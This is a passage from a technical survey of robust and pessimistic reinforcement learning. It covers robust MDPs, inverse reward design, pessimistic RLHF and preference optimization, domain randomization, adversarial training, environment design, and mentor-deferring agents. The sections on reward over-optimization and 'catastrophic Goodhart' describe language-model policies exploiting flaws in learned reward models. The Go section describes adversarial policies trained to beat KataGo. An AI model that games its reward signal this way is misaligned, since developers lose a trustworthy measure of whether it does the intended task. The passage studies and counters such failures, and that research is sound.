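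$$\begin{aligned}\max_{t,\,x\ge0}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad & t\le\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\quad\text{for every } i,\\ & \sum_a x(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.\end{aligned}$$

The second line describes exactly the visit counts that some policy can produce. In each state, the robust policy takes each action with probability proportional to its count in that state.

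A policy that maximizes the worst-case return over candidate reward functions may have to randomize. One of Grand-Clément's examples has one state and two actions. Under one candidate reward, the first action gives 1 and the second gives 0, and under the other these values are swapped. A policy that plays the first action with probability $x$ guarantees a discounted return of $\min\{x,1-x\}/(1-\gamma)$, which is largest at $x=1/2$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this policy guarantees 5, while always playing the same action guarantees 0.

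The example assumes that the agent doesn't see its rewards. If it sees them, it can pick at random once, learn which action is rewarded, and guarantee $\frac12+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 9.5. Adding all mixtures of the two rewards to the set brings the guarantee back down to 5, because both actions might then give a reward of 1/2 at every step.

Much of this advantage disappears if the kernel is uncertain too and rewards depend on the next state, because the expected reward of a step then involves a product of two unknowns. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating even one policy can then be NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set is an s-rectangular polytope. In the proof, the adversary chooses the probability of moving to each vertex of a graph, and the reward for moving to a vertex is minus the total probability of its neighbors. The lowest possible return is $-1+1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the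 size of the largest group of vertices that are all connected to each other, and finding $\omega$ is NP-hard. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the usual methods still work for compact, convex, s-rectangular sets.

### The written reward as evidence

A planner still needs a set of candidate rewards. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, infer this set from the reward the designer wrote. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, written with a particular training environment in mind. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training environment has no lava, so any reward for lava would have produced the same behavior there. The written reward is therefore not evidence of what the designer wants the robot to do about lava.

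Suppose the true reward of a trajectory is $w^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features such as the number of steps on grass. The designer writes weights $\tilde w$ instead of the true weights $w^*$. The model assumes that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature vector of the behavior that $\tilde w$ produces in training, and $\beta$ is higher for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over $w^*$. The exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore either sample some alternatives or treat the written reward as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of the behavior it produces in training.

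Maximizing expected return over this posterior wouldn't make the robot careful. Because return is linear in the reward, it amounts to planning with the average reward. If crossing a patch of lava is equally likely to be worth 20 or −20 and saves 4 in travel costs, the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

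$$\max_\xi\;\min_{w\in\{w_i\}}\;w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

Now the robot goes around. They also tried letting the adversary pick different weights at each time step, which is more conservative. This worked better in their tests, probably because of the sampling. An adversary with only one choice needs a single sampled $w$ that is bad for every kind of terrain.

The worst case also depends on the reference point, which is the feature vector assigned zero reward. If the features are shifted so that the second of two actions has all zeros, its reward is 0 under every $w$, and the worst-case planner picks it unless the first action is better under every $w$. The same shift doesn't change an ordinary planner's choice. Of the reference points tested, the average features from training worked best.

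The main experiment used small grid maps, with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and 5% lava in testing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot using their method, inverse reward design, entered lava in substantially fewer runs than one that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw features whose distribution depended on the terrain. All the methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. For the literal robot, this was because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target. Inverse reward design had to infer the reward from behavior planned on already classified terrain, which made the uncertainty about lava harder to recover.

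The method avoids anything unfamiliar, so the robot would also walk around "a giant pot of gold". The researchers suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases. The approach also needs realizability, meaning that the prior must include a reward function close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still keeps the written reward linear but allows any space of true rewards in which Bayesian inference is feasible.

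### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers of language models can't easily write down what makes an answer good, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to these comparisons and then train the language model to score highly on it. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$ with probability

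$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Fitting $r$ by maximum likelihood can lead to the same mistake a greedy learner makes in offline reinforcement learning. Suppose people preferred answer A to answer B in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, and preferred answer C to B in the only comparison between them. If B has reward 0, the estimate for A is 0.85 and the estimate for C is infinite, because raising C's reward always makes its single win more likely. A greedy learner therefore picks C. A pessimistic learner that uses 95% lower limits on the winning probabilities gets rewards of about 0.7 for A and −2.9 for C, so it picks A.

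In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy from maximum likelihood can fail, whereas a pessimistic version learns at a nearly optimal rate if the comparisons cover a good policy well enough. For a reward $\theta^\top\phi$ that is linear in known features, a pessimistic learner can maximize

$$\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-\nu)-B\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-\nu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-\nu)}.$$

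Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector, $\Sigma$ measures how much the comparisons reveal about each direction of $\theta$, and $B$ sets the confidence level. The reference vector $\nu$ is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the comparison probabilities.

Computing such a penalty is impractical for a large language model. Chen and colleagues describe an alternative that Cen and coauthors proposed in 2025, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). It builds on the standard training objective,

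$$J(r,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model before this training. The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to express the reward through the policy, so developers can train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

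For a fixed dataset, VPO adds a penalty to the reward-fitting problem, equal to $\alpha$ times the highest value of $J$ that any policy can reach, measured relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$. If two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, VPO chooses the one under which the best policy gains less. Expressed through the policy, this adds the term

$$-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

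to the DPO loss, which raises the probability of the reference policy's answers. If those are the answers in the dataset, pessimism about the reward becomes imitation of the data, much as in TD3+BC.

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers the optimistic version, which collects new comparisons as it learns. Its total loss over $T$ rounds grows with $\sqrt T$, but the bound contains the factor $e^{2r_{\max}+r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ limits the size of the reward parameters. At $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 163,000. A 2025 refinement by Li and Yan uses the current policy as the reference and avoids the exponential factor in bandit problems. Its loss grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or $T^{0.52}$ at $\beta=0.1$. Neither bound covers the pessimistic version.

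### Reward over-optimization

As training continues, a policy's score on the reward model can keep rising while its answers get worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites experiments by Gao and coauthors (2023) in which this happened once the policy had moved too far from the base model. If the learned reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility of an answer and $X$ is the error, then maximizing $U$ favors answers with high utility, but also answers with large positive errors.

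The KL penalty in the standard objective is a form of pessimism about the reward. By a standard inequality, every policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{X/\beta}\big].$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so training maximizes a lower bound on true utility. If the error is normally distributed under the base model with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, that term is $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the term is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

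Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed rewards can make the KL penalty fail. They raise the probability of a reward above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$ and otherwise leave the base model unchanged. As $t$ grows, the average reward stays at least about $c$ above the base model's, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the base model, for $t$ above 1. A policy whose reward exceeds 100,000 once in 10,000 answers has an average reward 15 higher than the base model's, with a KL divergence of only 0.0024 from it. If the reward were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.07 standard deviations. When the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility is light-tailed, such policies have almost the same true utility as the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic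 Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

If $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed and independent, optimization raises $V$ on average. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, and because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$. If both are normal with variance 1, each rises by $1/\beta$ on average, so half the apparent gain is a real gain in $V$.

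Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores were approximately normally distributed on 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, but harder to classify on 30,000 random strings. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. The best result scored 1.9 above average but was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.4, while raising the average score by about 0.02. This suggests light tails, although no search can cover all possible texts.

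Light tails alone don't rule out over-optimization, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and coauthors observed it because errors and utility are not independent. Suppose utility is standard normal, and the reward model is exact except for answers with utility between −1 and 1, whose scores have a normal error with variance 4. The model is unbiased at every level of utility. Yet nearly all of the very highest scores belong to mediocre answers with lucky errors, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise average utility much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

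### Stronger penalties and cautious selection

Chi-squared preference optimization penalizes a policy more heavily than KL does for favoring answers that are rare under $\pi_0$. As with chi-squared uncertainty sets, moving from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$ can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(X)}$, so a small chi-squared divergence limits the increase whenever the error has finite variance. The policy in the heavy-tail example has a KL divergence of 0.0024 but a chi-squared divergence of about 10 million. The method uses the penalty $\beta\big(\mathrm{KL}+\frac12\chi^2\big)$, which amounts to replacing $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ in DPO with $\beta\big(\pi/\pi_0+\log(\pi/\pi_0)\big)$.

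Suppose one answer in 1,000 from the base model exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 100, while all others score 0. At $\beta=10$, the best policy under the KL penalty produces the exploit 96% of the time, compared with 0.9% under the combined penalty. As with the pot of gold, if the rare answer really were worth 100, the cautious policy would give up nearly all of that value. The combined penalty also fails if the tail is heavy enough. When the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-1.5}$, its variance is infinite, and the chi-squared divergence also goes to zero in Kwa and colleagues' construction.

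Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, sample $n$ answers and return the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely as before, so $n$ controls how strongly selection can favor high scores. If one answer in 1,000 is an exploit, the best of 10 is an exploit 1% of the time and the best of 1,000 is an exploit 63% of the time. Under a more pessimistic rule, developers could sample 5,000 answers and pick at random from the top 1%, which would return an exploit about 10% of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if errors in the score are heavy-tailed and independent of utility, the average utility of answers above a score threshold falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises.

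Another pessimistic rule ranks the sampled answers by a lower estimate of their reward. One way to get this estimate is to train several reward models, called a reward ensemble, and take the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the spread. The same estimate can serve as the reward during training. Using it corrects only errors on which the models differ. Suppose five models all overrate long answers by 2 because the annotators did, and each also has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The lowest of the five scores is on average 1.16 below the models' shared expected score, so it still overrates long answers by 0.84. The models' disagreement doesn't reveal the shared error, and retraining on the same comparisons won't remove it.

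A bounded reward function rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Researchers who train agents on Atari games, for instance, clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can introduce its own error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if its reward treated that loss like a moderate one.

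## Adversarial training and domain randomization

A walking robot has too many possible states for a planner to list, but developers can simulate the robot and vary the simulator. Two families of methods train a neural-network policy on such variations so that it will also work on the real machine. Domain randomization draws simulators at random and maximizes the average return:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[R(\pi,P_\xi)\big].$$

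Here $\xi$ stands for the simulator's parameters, such as friction and mass, and $p$ is a distribution that the designer chooses. Adversarial training maximizes return against a second learner $\nu$, which developers train to make the first one fail:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}}\;R(\pi,\nu).$$

The adversary may push the robot, alter its actions, distort its observations or change the simulator's parameters. The set $\mathcal{N}$ limits how strong these disturbances can be.

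In the two-route example, domain randomization samples the new route's success rate uniformly between 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.7, above the known route's 0.6, so the driver takes the new route. With adversarial training, the driver stays on the known route, as with worst-case planning earlier.

Domain randomization matches the Bayesian criterion if $p$ is a posterior, although designers often just pick a range for each parameter. Adversarial training approximates the worst-case criterion, where the uncertainty set is the adversary's options.

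### Disturbed actions and observations

In an action-robust MDP, the adversary interferes with the agent's actions. In one version, the agent's chosen action takes effect with probability $1-\alpha$, and otherwise the adversary's choice replaces it. If $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for an action plus the discounted value of the next state, the best achievable value satisfies

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_a Q(s,a).$$

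If the best action is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0, the state is worth 9 at $\alpha=0.1$. Value iteration solves this equation exactly in small problems. But the adversary can only choose from the agent's own actions, so the model covers a misfiring motor but not a slippery floor.

In a state-adversarial MDP, the adversary chooses what the agent sees from a set $B(s)$ of observations similar to the true state $s$, but it can't change $s$ itself. For a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Finding the best policy is harder because the agent can't tell which state it is in. Suppose the left action gives a reward of 1 only in state A, the right action gives a reward of 1 only in state B, and the adversary can make each state look like the other. An agent that trusts its observations gets 0. Always going left guarantees 1 in A but 0 in B, and tossing a coin guarantees an expected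 reward of 0.5 in both. No policy is best from both states. Solving each state separately would give a value of 1 in each, which no single policy can guarantee in both.

### Why the robust guarantee doesn't carry over

If the uncertainty set contains the true environment, an exactly solved robust MDP gives a lower bound on the policy's return. A learned adversary $\hat\nu$ gives a bound in the other direction, because the worst adversary does at least as much damage as any particular one:

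$$\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}}R(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;R(\pi,\hat\nu).$$

A policy that scores 0.9 against the trained adversary might therefore score 0.2 against a better one.

Adversarial training usually gives the adversary a limited number of updates and doesn't check how close it is to the worst case. Theoretical guarantees for learned policies have to rule out an adversary that falls far short of the worst case. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) prove convergence for a method that nearly solves the adversary's problem every time the policy changes, assuming that the dynamics, costs and policy vary smoothly.

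Even a perfect adversary protects only against environments in its set. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) state this condition explicitly for teams of agents in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*. They also show that if each agent plans against its own worst case, their actions may not fit together, so their method uses one worst-case model for the whole team. The method did better than non-robust methods when conditions changed in simulated building climate control and a StarCraft game.

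With domain randomization, the average return can hide rare failures. A policy that gets zero return in 1% of simulators may lose only 1% of its average return. Training may also never sample some combinations of parameters. If a robot fails only when ten independent parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, random sampling will produce such a case about once in ten billion draws.

### Training against forces

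In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) reasoned that an error in a simulator acts on a robot much like an extra force. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force at the contact points that opposes motion. Their method, RARL, trains the policy for several iterations against a fixed adversary, then trains the adversary against the fixed policy, and repeats. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the adversary applies forces to the foot.

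*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL) trained 50 policies for each of five simulated tasks. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 7% higher than the best ordinary one on a running robot and 8% higher on a two-legged walker. It scored about 1% lower on a hopping robot and a swimming robot, and the same on an easy pendulum task. The RARL policies also performed better than the ordinary ones in simulations with different mass and friction.

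The limit on the adversary's force determines how cautious the policy becomes. At zero force, RARL is ordinary training. If the force is too great, no policy can succeed, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Pinto and colleagues compare the limit to the level of a CVaR criterion, since a stronger adversary produces worse outcomes, but they give no formula connecting the two. *LiRA* (2024) likewise treats the maximum disturbance as a setting the designer must fix in advance.

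Training two opponents together can also be unstable. Suppose the agent picks a number $x$, the adversary picks $y$, and the return is $xy$. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both follow their gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 140 steps. If they take turns, they circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

In practice, the adversary may also learn faster than the agent. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that this leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. To prevent this, the paper scores the adversary by the cost it causes per unit of squared disturbance. A cost of 10 from a squared disturbance of 1 then scores higher than a cost of 20 from a squared disturbance of 4.

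Another approach trains the policy against a group of adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) updates only the few that currently do the most damage. In the paper's experiments, updating every adversary instead produced a policy that performed poorly even against the worst adversary in its training group.

The test adversary also needs enough training. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a baseline driving policy had no collisions at first, but its performance fell rapidly as the test adversary improved. A policy trained in a nonzero-sum game, in which the adversary's reward is not simply the driver's loss, kept a failure rate of zero throughout. Stopping the test adversary's training early would have made the two policies look equally safe.

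### Training on the worst simulators

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra et al., 2016) makes domain randomization more cautious without training an adversary. In each iteration, the algorithm draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy using only the fraction $\epsilon$ of runs with the lowest returns. At $\epsilon=0.1$, it uses the worst 24 runs, and at $\epsilon=1$ it uses all of them, which is ordinary domain randomization.

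The stated objective is CVaR across simulators, which is the posterior CVaR criterion if the distribution over simulators is a posterior. However, a run can go badly because of the simulator or because of bad luck, and the algorithm can't separate the two causes using a single run. It therefore guards against a mixture of ambiguity and risk.

The table shows returns for the simulated hopper across a grid of masses, friction levels and other physical parameters.

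| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, average parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 |
| All simulators ($\epsilon=1$) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 |
| Worst 10% ($\epsilon=0.1$) | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% ($\epsilon=0.05$) | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 |

Randomization alone nearly doubled the mean. Training on the worst 10% of runs then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst 5% reduced both the mean and the 10th percentile and barely improved the 5th percentile, perhaps because each update used only 12 runs. Using a small $\epsilon$ from the start also made learning unstable, so the researchers used $\epsilon=1$ for the first 100 iterations.

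They also tested what happens when the designer forgets to vary a parameter. A policy trained with a single torso mass, while friction and other parameters varied, still worked over a broad range of masses, though it was less robust than a policy trained with varied masses. This is some evidence that robustness can extend beyond the parameter ranges chosen for training, but the test covered only one omitted parameter in a simulator.

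If data from the target environment are available, the designer can use them to update the distribution. In one test, the target's mass and friction were unknown and far from the values the initial distribution favored. The algorithm found a good policy with 11 episodes, while ordinary training from scratch would have needed more than 20,000. The target was another simulator of the same kind, so the true model was among those the algorithm could consider.

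### Randomization that widens itself

Choosing the ranges by hand takes many rounds of testing on the robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice for a robot hand at OpenAI. Their algorithm, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand and widens the range of each parameter as the policy improves:

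1. Pick a parameter, set it to one end of its current range, and draw the others at random.
2. Measure the policy's performance, and repeat until there are enough results for that end of the range.
3. If the average is above an upper threshold, widen the range at that end. If it is below a lower threshold, narrow it.
4. Continue training the policy on simulators drawn from the current ranges.

An easier task, turning a block to a series of target orientations, allows a direct comparison. The table gives the average number of targets each policy reached in a row over ten trials on the real hand, with each trial capped at 50.

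| Policy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy, original equipment | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Same policy, 2019 equipment | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Hand-chosen ranges, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges scored slightly higher in simulation than the one trained for the same time with automatic ranges, but it did far worse on the real hand. Akkaya and colleagues hadn't adjusted the hand-chosen ranges to match changes in the hardware. The simulation score didn't reflect this, because the test simulators used much the same ranges.

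In 10 trials with sensors inside the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed a full 43-step sequence twice and at least half of it six times. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the sequence and reached the halfway point twice. These results are too old to show what current robots can do, but they are still useful for comparing training methods on the same machine.

Randomization also mattered for the vision system. Without it, the network that estimated the cube's orientation was off by 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With it, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

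Each simulated episode has its own fixed physics, so a policy with memory can learn about the physics as it acts, much as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. In simulation, the policy at first took about 5.6 seconds to turn the cube over, and about 4 seconds after some practice. When the researchers erased its memory, it slowed down and then improved again. It also partly adapted to a broken finger joint.

The algorithm widens the ranges as far as the policy can handle, which may be less than the real environment requires. It also varies only the parameters the designers included. Akkaya and colleagues added random disturbances to cover physical effects they hadn't modeled, but measurements in the simulator can't show whether they were sufficient.

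### Choosing environments by regret

If the adversary can design the whole environment, it can make the task impossible. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent learning to find a goal among obstacles. Placing the obstacles at random rarely produces anything like a maze. A worst-case adversary walls off the goal, so every policy gets zero reward and the agent learns nothing.

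They have the adversary maximize regret instead of minimizing return. Because regret depends on the best achievable return, which is unknown, their method, PAIRED, estimates that return by training a second agent, the antagonist, in the same environments. For an environment $\theta$, the estimated regret is

$$R_\theta(\pi^{A})-R_\theta(\pi^{P}),$$

where $\pi^A$ is the antagonist's policy and $\pi^P$ is the policy of the agent that will be deployed, called the protagonist. The adversary and the antagonist try to increase this difference, and the protagonist tries to reduce it. An impossible maze gives a difference of zero because both agents fail, and an easy maze gives zero because both succeed. A maze in which the antagonist scores 0.9 and the protagonist 0.3 gives 0.6, so the adversary prefers it. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to find harder mazes that are still solvable.

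Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, then any minimax regret policy does too, provided the gap between success and failure scores is larger than the range of scores within each. For example, suppose successes score between 0.8 and 1 and failures score between 0 and 0.2. A policy that succeeds in every solvable environment never has a regret above 0.2. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret of at least 0.6 there, so it cannot minimize the maximum regret. Dennis and colleagues also report that agents trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar test environments than agents trained with domain randomization or a worst-case adversary.

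The guarantee applies to true regret, which PAIRED can only estimate. If neither agent can yet solve a maze, the maze's estimated regret is zero even if a solution exists. The optimizer's curse can also make the estimate too high, because PAIRED compares the antagonist's best run, which may be lucky, with the protagonist's average run. If every run succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, at least one of four antagonist runs succeeds 94% of the time, so the estimated regret averages about 0.44 even though the true regret is zero.

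Later methods estimate regret in other ways, but these estimates can also be poor. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that the estimates used in practice tracked the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so agents spent much of their training in environments they had already mastered. They propose choosing environments by "learnability" instead. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) defines this as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, so it is highest for environments the agent solves half the time. But choosing by learnability loses minimax regret's guarantee, because an environment that the agent always fails but could learn to solve has high regret and zero learnability. Learnability is also highest where success depends only on a fair coin toss, although the agent has nothing to learn there.

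*TRACED* (2025) adds the error in predicting the next state to a common regret estimate and claims a tighter bound on the estimate's error. However, its proof gives only an upper bound on how much prediction error contributes to regret. If the actual contribution is zero, adding the prediction error makes the estimate worse.

Even exact regret can stop being useful for training. Suppose a goal is behind one of two identical doors, and the agent has time to open only one. An agent that knew the right door would always succeed, so no policy can bring its largest regret across the two cases below 0.5. An adversary that maximizes regret will keep choosing these cases, even if the agent could still reduce a regret of 0.3 in ordinary mazes. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) showed that learning does stall in this way. Its algorithm, ReMiDi,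 keeps improving the policy in the remaining environments without giving up the minimax regret guarantee.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a favorable test for adversarial training because the rules are known exactly and the opponent can only make legal moves. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learns through self-play, a form of adversarial training in which the opponent is a copy of the program. Its average play is far stronger than any human's.

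*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that adversaries trained with less than 14% of KataGo's training compute won over 99% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and over 97% when it searched enough to be superhuman. The adversaries lost to human amateurs, so they beat KataGo by exploiting its specific weaknesses rather than by being better at Go.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already added positions from known attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training in which the program and an adversary took turns improving, and built another program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often these adversaries won at different amounts of search,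 measured in visits per move. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits, while the transformer program reached top human level at 32,768.

| Defense | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81% |
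| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows for the same defense involve different adversaries, so the differences between them don't isolate the effect of search.

The defenses worked against the attacks used in training. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the previous adversary at 256 visits. The defenses protected only partly against new attacks. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defended program's training compute, won only 4% at 4,096 visits. A different adversary, with 26% of the compute, won 42% even at 65,536 visits.

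The program lost these games because it had not faced strong enough worst-case opponents in training. Model error can't explain the losses, since the program trained under the same rules and the adversaries made only legal moves. However, the adversaries could play as many games as they needed against a frozen copy of the program to find its weaknesses, whereas friction and wind aren't chosen to exploit a robot's weaknesses. So the win rates don't predict how often a robot with similar training would fail in ordinary use.

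Finding attacks in the nine-round experiment also took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, training against a population of different strategies, or letting the program keep adapting after deployment.

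## Irreversible mistakes: deferring to a mentor and infra-Bayesian learning

A Go program that loses a game can start another, but some mistakes outside a simulator are permanent. A trap is a state, or group of states, that the agent can't leave and in which it earns little reward. The usual guarantees for learning agents fail when there are traps, because an agent that explores enough to learn everything will eventually enter one. For example, if one action in ten leads to a trap, an agent that picks a random action on 1% of steps and otherwise acts safely has a 63% chance of entering the trap within 1,000 steps.

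Exploring less doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent has two untried actions, one leading to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to 0. If the agent doesn't know which is which, it can only guess, and nothing it learns after a wrong guess will help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

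Most learning theory avoids the problem of traps by assumption. Some analyses reset the agent after every episode, and others assume that it can always return to any state. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from the states it has already reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell does perfectly well, because no policy could do better there. A Bayes-adaptive agent can avoid a trap without such assumptions, but only if its prior assigns the trap a high enough probability.

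### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give the agent a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose actions on its behalf. The agent has a countable list of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history. It also has a list of policies the mentor might be following. It starts with a positive prior probability for every item on both lists and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it does the following:

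1. Rank the world-models by posterior probability, and take them from the top until their total probability exceeds a fixed number $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$.
2. Find the policy with the best worst-case value over the set, $Y=\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V^\pi_\nu$, where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected discounted return of $\pi$ in world-model $\nu$ from the current history on.
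3. Draw one world-model and one mentor policy from the posteriors, and compute the value $X$ of following that policy in that model.
4. Let the mentor act if $X$ exceeds $Y$ plus a random positive number, or if $Y=0$. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

If four models have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains the first two at $\beta=0.8$ and the first three at $\beta=0.95$. A higher $\beta$ therefore makes the agent more pessimistic. The random number in step 4 can be arbitrarily small, so the agent keeps some chance of deferring whenever the mentor might do better.

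The first theorem concerns performance. It assumes that the true environment $\mu$ is on the list of world-models, that the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ is on the list of policies, and that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Then, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big(V^{\pi^\beta}_\mu-V^{\pi^m}_\mu\big)\ge0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta_t\to0,$$

where $\pi^\beta$ is the pessimistic policy and $\theta_t$ is the probability of deferring at step $t$. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking.

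The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives a reward of 1/2. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

The performance theorem compares the agent and the mentor from whatever history the agent has produced, so it would still hold if the agent had already fallen into a trap. Preventing that is the job of the second theorem. Let $E$ be any event that a program can detect from the history within set limits on time and memory. Suppose the list contains every world-model that can run within related limits, and that the true environment is one of them. Let $\mu_E$ be a model that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and let $w(\mu_E)$ be its prior probability. Then

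$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

The designers don't have to define $E$ or even think of it. If the mentor never causes $E$ either, the same bound applies to $E$ ever happening.

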